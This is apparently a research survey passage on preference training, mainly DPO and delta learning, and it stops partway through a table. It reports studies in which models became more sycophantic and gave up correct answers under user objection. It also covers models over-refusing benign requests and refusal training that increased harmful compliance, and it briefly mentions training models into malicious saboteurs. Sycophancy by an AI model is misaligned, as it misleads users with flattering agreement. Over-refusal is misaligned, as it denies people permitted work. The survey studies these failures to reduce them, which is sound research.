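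The clearest evidence comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). Delta learning pairs a chosen response from one model with a rejected response from a weaker one, in the hope that the student learns from the difference. In a first test, Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed every response from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the chosen and rejected responses together raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

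They then tried to replace the preference data behind Tülu 3, a leading open recipe at the time. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had finished supervised fine-tuning and averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. For each prompt, they took the chosen response from one small model and the rejected response from the next smaller model in its family, without using a judge.

| Preference data | Chosen model's average | Rejected model's average | Student after DPO |
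|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The best of these cheap datasets matched the original, which used models of around 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judging. In two of the three datasets, both models that wrote the responses were weaker on average than the student, but the student still improved.

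The averages slightly overstate the result. All three models that wrote the chosen responses were better than the student at MATH, a set of competition problems, so the student's gains there could be ordinary imitation. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a stricter test. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 on it and the student 76.0, yet training with that model's responses as the chosen ones raised the student's score to 79.8. The student evidently learned from the pairs to do something better than either of the models that wrote them.

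The difference in quality between the two models that wrote the responses mattered more than how good either model was, up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse than it was before training. In those two runs, the student became less likely to produce both the chosen and the rejected responses. The researchers suspect it was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

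They also analysed why two weak teachers can help a stronger student, using a simple classifier (logistic regression). The student and both teachers each have a vector of parameters, and $\theta^*$ is the vector that classifies everything correctly. Preferring the chosen teacher's labels to the rejected teacher's moves the student, on average, along the difference between the teachers' vectors, with both scaled to length one. A model's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. With the right amount of training, the student improves if

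$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle>0$$

The subscripts stand for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student (0). Each $e$ is the part of a model's scaled vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$ and represents that model's errors. The first term is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, even if the student is more accurate than both. The second term does harm when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's, which random errors rarely do in a space with many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

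A version of the failure-rate limit also appears in the formula. If the student's error rate is 3% instead of 20% and the teachers stay the same, the useful term is 39 times smaller, but the largest possible harmful term is only about 5 times smaller. The teachers' errors therefore matter more when the student makes few errors.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 3 models, describes delta learning at full scale. The developers found that further fine-tuning their reasoning model on responses from Qwen3 32B made it worse. They instead used those responses as the chosen half of preference pairs and generated the rejected half with the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, to make the gap in quality as wide as they could. They filtered only the chosen responses, because they thought a mistake in a rejected response might provide a useful contrast. They also relied on this pair of models because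 few open reasoning models existed at the time, which made a varied pool hard to assemble.

For the version that answers without a long reasoning stage, they combined pairs from the same two Qwen models with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other. Over the whole DPO stage, the 7B model's MATH score rose from 65.1 to 79.6 and its AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3. Its safety score barely changed (89.5 to 89.9), and the 32B model's fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Training on pairs with a wide gap in general ability evidently doesn't necessarily reduce every kind of failure, and it can increase some. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a student trained to prefer Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's was far more sycophantic than one trained on the reverse preference.

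When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the responses also differ in ways unrelated to quality. These differences are the same in every pair, so collecting more pairs does not average them out. Curci and colleagues argue that this makes delta learning less reliable than it first seemed. When they trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, the benchmark average changed by −0.1 points on average across several such pairs. Six other student models also did worse with responses from a single pair of models than with the judged data.

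Pair accuracy, DPO's own measure, was about 27% higher in the single-pair runs than with the judged data, which suggests that the students had found an easy way to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Length was one clue, since the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the judged data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such gap, but on mathematics prompts a simple classifier could still separate the responses fairly well using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 for one of these model pairs and 1.00 for a more extreme pair of models.

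This is good evidence that the clues exist but weaker evidence that they caused the poor results, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the clues and retrain. They also did not test the Qwen 2.5 models that worked best for Geng and colleagues, who matched the judged data with two different students. Delta learning may simply depend a lot on which two models write the pairs.

### A judged pool of many models

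When a judge scores a pool of responses from several models, the same model can write the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to the next. The Tülu 3 developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts from a range of strong models, had GPT-4o score them, and paired the top response with a lower-scoring one. A quirk of any one model is a poor predictor of which response was chosen, unless the quirk raises the judge's scores or the better models share it. If the best models also write the longest answers, the model being trained can still learn to favor longer answers.

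The chosen and rejected responses in these pairs differ mostly in how well they suit the judge's taste, which another judge may not share. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including Tülu 3's, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Geng and colleagues' labels were about as noisy, even though they used no judge and simply labelled the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o's preference matched those labels 80.5% of the time. Such disagreement suggests that many pairs contain two responses of similar quality, though it doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong. Training on pairs of similar quality is unlikely to penalise a particular failure.

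Despite noisy labels, Tülu 3's dataset produced the best average results of the five in the two models that Djuhera and colleagues examined most closely. They then selected pairs from all five datasets for prompt quality and agreement with the reward model. The resulting set was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and produced better results.

Curci and colleagues built pairs from nine models without a judge to see how much of the pool's advantage comes from variety alone. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark results and always chose the response from the higher tier. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B. A third student improved slightly and a fourth did not. These results were all well below those from the judged data, so variety seems to account for only part of the advantage.

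Better components can also make a judged pool worse. OLMo 3 replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the models that wrote the responses, but the new data gave no gains and even hurt the student. When all the responses are good, the gap between chosen and rejected may be too small, as happened with the two largest Qwen models. However, the judge changed at the same time, so the small gap may not be the cause.

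### Failures written to order

A developer who deliberately writes the rejected responses can make the two responses in each pair differ in one selected respect. Geng and colleagues did this with a harmless feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before they trained it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training data | Headings per response afterwards |
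|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The student learned that more headings were better and kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading, even though the chosen responses had only three. Constructed pairs can therefore change behaviour dramatically, and a developer who uses them to penalise scolding might end up with a model that never corrects anyone. However, the untrained model already used headings freely, so the experiment does not show whether constructed pairs would work as well against a behaviour the model almost never shows.

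Real failures are harder to isolate than headings, because the scriptwriter's style can predict whether a response is labeled chosen or rejected as well as the failure does. Style predicted the label much less well in the therapy dialogues with autistic children, where GPT-4.1 supplied both chosen and rejected replies. That may help explain why DPO worked there, though the student model's high failure rate may have mattered more.

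### Ordinary responses as the rejected half

Sometimes the developer wants to change the student's normal behaviour. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small chat models new personalities, eleven in all, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. They described each character in about ten statements, gave these to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and told it to play the part. The larger model's replies to a set of prompts became the chosen responses, and the student's replies to the same prompts, without any instructions, became the rejected ones.

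Those rejected replies can be good answers in other respects. An accurate, polite reply provides a useful contrast when the target trait is sarcasm, simply because it isn't sarcastic. Failure here means lacking the trait, and a normal chat model fails almost every time. Sampling only the student would therefore have produced few usable pairs, so the teacher supplied the replies that showed the trait.

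Maiya and colleagues tested how well the new characters persisted by having the original model answer first, in its usual manner, and then asking the trained model to say more. A classifier predicted from the second reply which of the eleven characters the model had learned. After DPO alone, the classifier scored 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.84 for Gemma 3 4B, where 1 is perfect. Further fine-tuning on the models' own reflections and in-character conversations raised the scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

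It is less clear how much the rejected replies contributed. When a developer rejects a model's own responses indiscriminately, the updates that make those responses less likely cancel out on average at the start of training, and the loss here also included a separate term that rewarded imitating the chosen replies. The chosen replies also came from a different model, GLM, so the students may have picked up some of its habits along with the character. Separating these effects would require fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone, and also having each student generate the chosen replies by playing the character itself.

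The malicious character illustrates the asymmetry in the failure-rate limit. Ordinary chat models rarely give deliberately harmful advice, but the same kind of pairs, with harmful replies as the chosen responses, helped turn all three models into saboteurs.

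## Sycophancy

OLMo 3 became much more sycophantic during DPO, although its preference pairs contained no examples of the behaviour that increased. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues, traces the change to the models that wrote the pairs. The paper is the best evidence so far against judging a preference dataset by its visible failures. Some other attempts to reduce sycophancy with DPO used pairs about sycophancy but left the model as sycophantic as before.

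### Giving way to an objection

Blank and colleagues asked each model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge, and then had the user object to the answer. The objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook proves the model wrong. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of correct answers that the model then changes to wrong ones, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 wordings of the objection, with greedy decoding. The study used only questions that all 49 models answered correctly at first. Only 1,032 of 14,042 questions qualified, so the rates apply to easy questions.

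OLMo-3-7B gave way 12.5% of the time before DPO and 31.6% afterwards. The final reinforcement learning stage left the rate at 33.0%. Nearly half of the DPO pairs were the delta-learning pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B, and most of the rest were GPT-4.1's picks from a pool of 23 models. Training the base model on each part separately gave these results:

| DPO data | Sycophantic agreement | MMLU accuracy |
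|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| Full OLMo 3 set | 31.6% | 57.5% |
| Judged pairs only | 21.1% | 57.2% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 35% (38.1% in the appendix) | 57.7% |
| Delta-learning pairs, chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% | 39.3% |

Swapping the labels nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 17 points, partly because 21% of the answers no longer contained a readable choice. Unreadable answers don't explain the 0.6% in the sycophancy test, though, since almost every reply there was readable.

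The swapped model still usually gave way when the user named a specific wrong answer. Blank and colleagues tested six such objections, such as "No, the answer is B". The base model gave way 97.5% of the time, the delta-learning model 98.7% and the swapped model 81.7%. The base model's failure rate was therefore 12.5% when the user supplied no alternative and 97.5% when the user did, and in the second case DPO had almost no room to raise it.

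### Predicting the student from its teachers

Suppose someone shows you two responses and tells you that the chosen model, $C$, wrote one and the rejected model, $R$, wrote the other. If the two models give a response $y$ the probabilities $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$, the chance that $C$ wrote $y_1$ is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

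This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $r(y)=\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. Delta-learning labels therefore reward whatever the chosen model writes more often than the rejected one, good or bad. Blank and colleagues approximate this reward for sycophantic replies by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the chosen and rejected models' sycophantic agreement rates. These rates are 13.6% for Qwen3-32B and 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B, so the reward for the OLMo 3 pairs is about 3.1. If the two rates were equal, the reward would be zero, however high they were.

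The derivation covers only the prompts in the training set. Applying it to objections to exam answers assumes that the student generalises from the teachers' ordinary responses to a situation the training pairs don't contain.

To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students from the same base model, with teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. A linear fit to the published rates predicts about 16% sycophancy for a student of two equally sycophantic teachers, slightly above the base model's 12.5%. The predicted rate rises by about 6 points for each unit of the log-ratio. The judged pairs also fit the pattern if one averages the rates of the models that wrote them.

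The correlation depends heavily on one teacher. Six of the teacher pairs include Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low failure rate produces all the extreme log-ratios. Among the other ten pairs, $R^2$ is only about 0.2, although their narrower range of log-ratios would weaken any correlation.

Model size is a rival explanation, because the larger teacher is usually the more sycophantic one. Only four runs separate the two:

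| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

The OLMo 2 students moved in the direction that the teachers' sycophancy predicts. The Qwen3 students moved further, but in the opposite direction. Preferring the larger model made them more sycophantic, even though the larger model was slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one. Students may be learning something broader about larger models that also affects sycophancy.

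Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer after 0.6% of objections that named no alternative and 59.1% of those that did. It may keep its answer after a bare objection mainly because it has no other answer to copy. If so, preference pairs that favor a model more responsive to its users could also teach a student to respond to objections, though nobody has tested this.

Tülu-3-8B shows that the starting rate alone determines little. It began at 11.4%, almost the same as OLMo 3. Its original DPO data, a judged pool of responses from many models, lowered the rate to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. Yet on objections that named a wrong answer, the replacement data lowered Tülu's rate from 71.4% to 59.7%. Blank and colleagues argue that the choice of objections doesn't affect their conclusions, because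 models rank in mostly the same order on both sets. That is hard to accept for Tülu, because the replacement data raised its rate on one set and lowered it on the other.

### Imitation against contrast

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised OLMo 3's rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, even with a learning rate five times as high. Six other methods that use both good and bad responses (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) produced rates between 32.4% and 44.5%. Some of the highest figures are less reliable because many replies to an objection had no readable answer: nearly half after one of the APO runs and more than a quarter after IPO. Almost all replies after ORPO were readable, and its rate was still 44.1%.

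Contrast also explains how the student surpassed its teacher, Qwen3-32B. The teacher gave way only 13.6% of the time, about as often as the untrained student, so imitating it perfectly would hardly have changed the student. The student learned to move away from Qwen3-0.6B and went further than the teacher, much as the model trained to prefer three headings over two ended up with 81.

### Looking for the responsible pairs

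Blank and colleagues searched the OLMo 3 data for examples of the behaviour and found none. Only 4% of the pairs involve multi-turn conversations. A keyword search followed by a language model's review left 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact. In most of those, the user was asking for an update, and both responses supplied it.

A language model judge was also used to check whether the pairs reward agreement more generally. It scored how strongly each response endorsed the user's stance, without knowing which response was chosen. Chosen and rejected responses agreed with the user about equally often, 5.9% and 6.4% of the time. In 3,761 pairs, exactly one response endorsed a false claim by the user. That response was rejected in about 3,400 of these pairs and chosen in about 400 (10.6%). Based on these visible failures alone, one would have expected DPO to make the model less sycophantic.

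Two automated methods did no better. The first measures how DPO changed the model's internal activity on the sycophancy test and treats that change as a direction. It then ranks every preference pair by how closely the difference between its chosen and rejected responses aligns with that direction. On an earlier problem, in which distracting text led a model to comply with bad requests, removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced that behaviour by 63%. Removing 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

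The second method, logit-linear selection, selects pairs whose chosen response becomes relatively more likely when the model is told to yield to social pressure. Training a student on the 25,000 top-ranked delta-learning pairs made it at most 3 points more sycophantic than training it on 25,000 random ones, and made no difference with OLMo 3's own training settings. The method did work on an older dataset not made with delta learning.

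The signal seems to be spread thinly over most of the pairs. Training on a random subset of 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised the rate from 12.5% to only 14.3%, while 50,000 pairs raised it to 27.3% and 75,000 to 31.1%, about the level of the full OLMo 3 model. A filter that leaves 75,000 typical pairs in the data will therefore probably fail.

### Blocking the change inside the model

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire took up the same problem in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). They also found that a judge marked fewer than 1% of the OLMo 3 responses as sycophantic, and more of the rejected responses than the chosen ones. They built a better detector from the base model's internal activity, and removing the 30,000 pairs it ranked highest reduced sycophancy slightly. But the words that set off this detector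 in the training data were mostly formatting and sentence boundaries, and looked no different from those that set off a random detector.

They then left the data alone and changed the training. They computed a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, and added a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big]$$

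Here $z$ is the model's internal activity on a training response, $\nu$ measures how much the preference margin depends on the component of $z$ along $v$, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The model can still represent sycophancy, but training penalizes it for using that representation to tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

With the best version of the penalty, OLMo-3-7B stayed about as sycophantic as the base model and kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The approach also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data or adjusting the reward of individual examples did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but also loses some of DPO's benefits. Some other versions of the penalty also failed.

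This suggests that the increase occurs through a direction the model already uses to represent sycophancy, even though readers and judges can't find sycophancy in the text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because penalizing that direction might hold sycophancy steady regardless of what was pushing it up.

These experiments rule out a simple form of the failure-rate claim, in which a model changes only the behaviours that its rejected responses display. The sycophancy rate started so low that it could fall by at most 12.5 points, and the swapped pairs reduced it by 11.9 without containing a single example of sycophancy. The rate had much more room to rise, and the ordinary pairs raised it. A developer who wants to predict such changes needs to test the models that write the pairs, because reading these pairs would have revealed nothing. Blank and colleagues recommend using teachers with similar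 sycophancy rates, or a judge that chooses from a large pool.

### Which stage of training is to blame

OLMo 3 may be unusual. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after every stage of training and concluded that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how often it showed "social" sycophancy, such as validating users who behaved badly. The table gives each model's rate before and after preference training.

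| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% | 53.4% → 48.0% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% |
| Social sycophancy | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% | 76.6% → 74.2% |

The rate rose in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four cases involved OLMo 3, so the direction matches what Blank and colleagues found, but the rise in the first row was 3 points, compared with 19 in their work.

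Differences in the objections probably explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write rebuttals that escalate from plain disagreement to appeals to authority, arguments and citations. These give the model more reason to change its answer than "Are you sure?" does, and the base model already gave in to 60% of them. Blank and colleagues likewise saw no increase when the user named an alternative. OLMo 3 already gave in to strong objections before DPO, so DPO may mostly have taught it to give in to weak ones.

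Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activates a sycophancy direction. Preference data scored about as high on average as fine-tuning data in two of the three model families, but there was far less of it, and the top-scoring datasets all came from fine-tuning. These scores are weak evidence about DPO because it learns from the difference between two responses, so two datasets with the same average score could push a model in opposite directions.

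Some of the disagreement about the origins of sycophancy comes from treating separate behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, including base models, which had only been pretrained. Every base model already shifted towards a claim placed in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. But when a user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), the base models largely kept their answers. All the models with further training backed down more often than the base models they came from.

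In Tülu 3, that tendency was strongest after fine-tuning and DPO reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage, including DPO. Three separate studies thus agree that Tülu's original DPO data made the model more resistant to objections, although the data also made it side with users' opinions more often.

Yao and colleagues also show that a model that switches to the user's answer less often isn't necessarily less sycophantic. They define a model's lead as the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the user's remark shrinks the lead, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. A model can therefore switch less often because it is more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, even if the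 push is unchanged.

### How far people reward agreement

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer to hear that they are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this against three collections of human judgements. They used a language model to score how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

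| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference is harmless, because people also favoured agreement with true claims. In the worrying cases, where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects who judged the responses and what the organisers asked them to do. Chatbot Arena's judges were ordinary users choosing the answer they liked.

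The overall preference for agreeable responses is weak, but it could still matter. Leaving out ties, the preferred response was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. With that preference, the exact RLHF solution at $\beta=0.1$ would increase the odds of agreeing 35-fold, although an ordinary training run should have a much smaller effect.

The labels in OLMo 3's data were stricter than these people. They favoured a response that endorsed a false claim only about one time in ten, and the model still became more sycophantic. Preference data can raise sycophancy by openly rewarding agreement, as Shapira and colleagues describe, or through differences between the models that wrote the responses. Checking the data for rewarded agreement won't detect the effect of those differences.

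### Perfect training accuracy and no improvement

Developers have also used DPO to make models less sycophantic. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers personal advice, where models endorse users' actions far more often than people do. When Qwen3-8B took an explicit side on a set of advice questions, it endorsed the user 82.6% of the time. People did so about 51% of the time, which was the target.

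As a baseline, the model answered each of 1,000 questions ten times, and a judge labelled each response as endorsing, neutral or critical. One response counted as better than another if it had the same label as a human's answer to the question and the other did not. After three passes of DPO, the model ranked every pair correctly and the loss had fallen to 0.0004. On new questions, it endorsed users 89.4% of the time. The rise from the baseline isn't statistically significant, but the rate clearly did not fall towards 51%.

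Failures were common here and the responses were the model's own, so the reason can't be a shortage of failures, but it may be a shortage of good responses. The model took an explicit side in only 11.5% of its answers and was critical in about a sixth of those, so it openly criticised the user in about 2% of its answers. If these rates were the same for every question, ten samples would include at least one open criticism for 18% of questions and at least one open endorsement for 63%. The human answers that took a side were split about evenly, so pairs favouring endorsement probably outnumbered pairs favouring criticism by more than three to one.

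The same method worked when users said they intended to harm someone. The share of explicit answers that endorsed the plan fell from 52.3% to 8.4%. Criticism was always the right answer to these prompts, so every preference pair favoured it. The model also criticised more often before training than it did on the earlier prompts. It did so in about 7.5% of its answers, often enough for ten samples to include at least one criticism for roughly half of the prompts.

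Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew about the shortage when they designed their main method. They added candidates that the model wrote from the perspective of other people in the story, such as the user's partner. The model then judged which candidates everyone involved could accept, and those became the chosen responses. Endorsement on the advice questions fell to 48.9%.

With plain DPO on the pool enlarged by the extra candidates, endorsement stayed at 80.2% on the questions used for tuning. It fell to 57.3% only when the loss included a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This fits the mathematics of DPO, which can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses without making the chosen response more likely.

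As a side effect of the borrowed perspectives, the model trained on the statements of harmful intent answered 26.7% of the test prompts as if it were a character in the user's story, for example by describing its own hurt feelings. Another round of training reduced this to 4.9%.

### Scripted and self-generated sycophancy

In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared rejected responses from different sources. They measured how often the model sided with the user on questions where the user first states an opinion. Random guessing would side with the user about 45% of the time. GPT-4o wrote a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic response to each of 400 training prompts, and each model also wrote its own sycophantic responses when instructed to. The last two columns average the results over three topics.

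| Method | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | None | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| DPO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| SPIN | GPT-4o | The model itself | 90.3% | 85.5% |
| NPO | The model itself | The model itself | 63.6% | 88.5% |

SPIN works much like DPO but uses the model's own responses as the rejected ones, so comparing the two methods comes close to isolating the effect of where rejected responses come from. The source made no difference for Llama, but self-generated responses helped Qwen, mostly on political questions, where the sycophancy rate fell from 79.5% to 67.8%.

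NPO mainly makes rejected responses less likely and only weakly encourages good ones. Using the same rejected responses as SPIN, it did far better on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen. The training objective evidently mattered, as well as the source of the responses.

The comparison is not a fair test of scripted failures. DPO and SPIN each used one pass through 400 pairs at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so the updates may have been too small to change much, as in the counselling pilot. The self-generated responses were also partly scripted, because the model wrote them under an instruction that was missing from the test prompts. That instruction was hardly needed, since both models sided with the user about 90% of the time without it.

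A placebo run would help interpret both null results and successes. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes one in its anti-sycophancy training. This second DPO run uses the same prompts and number of updates, but draws the chosen and rejected responses at random from one pool. Any change that appears in both runs comes from the training process and not from a preference for honest answers.

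Reducing one form of sycophancy may also do little to reduce another. Ling and colleagues refined NPO further and reduced how often Llama sided with users' opinions from 90.4% to 49.0%, close to chance. On factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Llama's rate of following the user fell only from 41.0% to 38.7%. Compared with Llama's, Qwen's rate fell much less on opinions, from 90.9% to 77.5%, but more on facts, from 63.6% to 56.5%.

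## Refusal and over-refusal

A model can fail by complying with a harmful request (harmful compliance) or by refusing a benign one (over-refusal). These failures occur on different prompts, unlike in the counselling experiment, where a model could either argue with or give in to the same client. One rate can therefore be near zero while the other is high. For example, a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

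Training against one failure can easily increase the other. Suppose a model complies with 3% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of benign ones, and preference training multiplies its odds of refusing by four on every prompt. Harmful compliance falls to 0.8%, but over-refusal rises to 11%, so the expected number of failures over 100 requests of each kind rises from 6 to about 12. When both rates are already this low, a general push towards refusal adds more failures than it removes, so the model has to learn from the preference pairs to tell the two kinds of request apart. This requires pairs where the rejected response complies with a harmful request and pairs where it refuses a benign one, but a model that rarely fails produces few responses of either kind.

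### Both failures in recent models

In Anthropic's recent models, the two rates have moved separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. However, it responded badly to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. On cybersecurity requests to its coding agent, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, from June, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

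These results are for the model itself, and users may see quite different refusal rates. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers saw Fable 5 refuse about 35% of the tasks in one test of long projects, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another. These tests used different prompts from Anthropic's, and Anthropic also runs separate classifiers that block risky uses and some benign ones. When a classifier flagged a task, an older model took over. A developer who measured over-refusal on the finished product would get a high failure rate, but preference training on the model would do little to reduce refusals that come from a classifier.

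### Training a model to refuse and getting more compliance

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues gave further refusal training to two models that already refused most unsafe requests. The models had little room to improve, and the training made both much less safe.

"Unintentional Unalignment" used about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and sampled two responses to each from the model to be trained. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a general reward model chose the preferred one. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. The training set included nothing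 meant to make the models more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

The trouble came from prompts for which both responses were refusals, which made up more than 70% of the total. On these prompts, DPO trained the model to raise the probability of one refusal and lower that of a very similar one. Likelihood displacement is most severe when the two responses are this similar, and much of the probability that the refusals lost went to compliant answers.

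Llama complied with about a quarter of the prompts, but this gave training few pairs that set a refusal against a compliant answer. Its failures were concentrated on certain prompts, where it tended to comply both times. If every prompt had carried the same risk, 38% of the pairs would have been mixed. Because over 70% of the pairs were made of two refusals and the overall refusal rate was 74.4%, at most 9% could have been mixed, or about 33 pairs. This assumes that Llama refused as often when it wrote the pairs, at temperature 1, as in the later test at 0.7.

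Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. They added a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen response, they switched to human-labelled refusals and non-refusals written by a range of other models, and they kept only the 5% of original pairs whose two responses were least similar by their measure. The middle columns show the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
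|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
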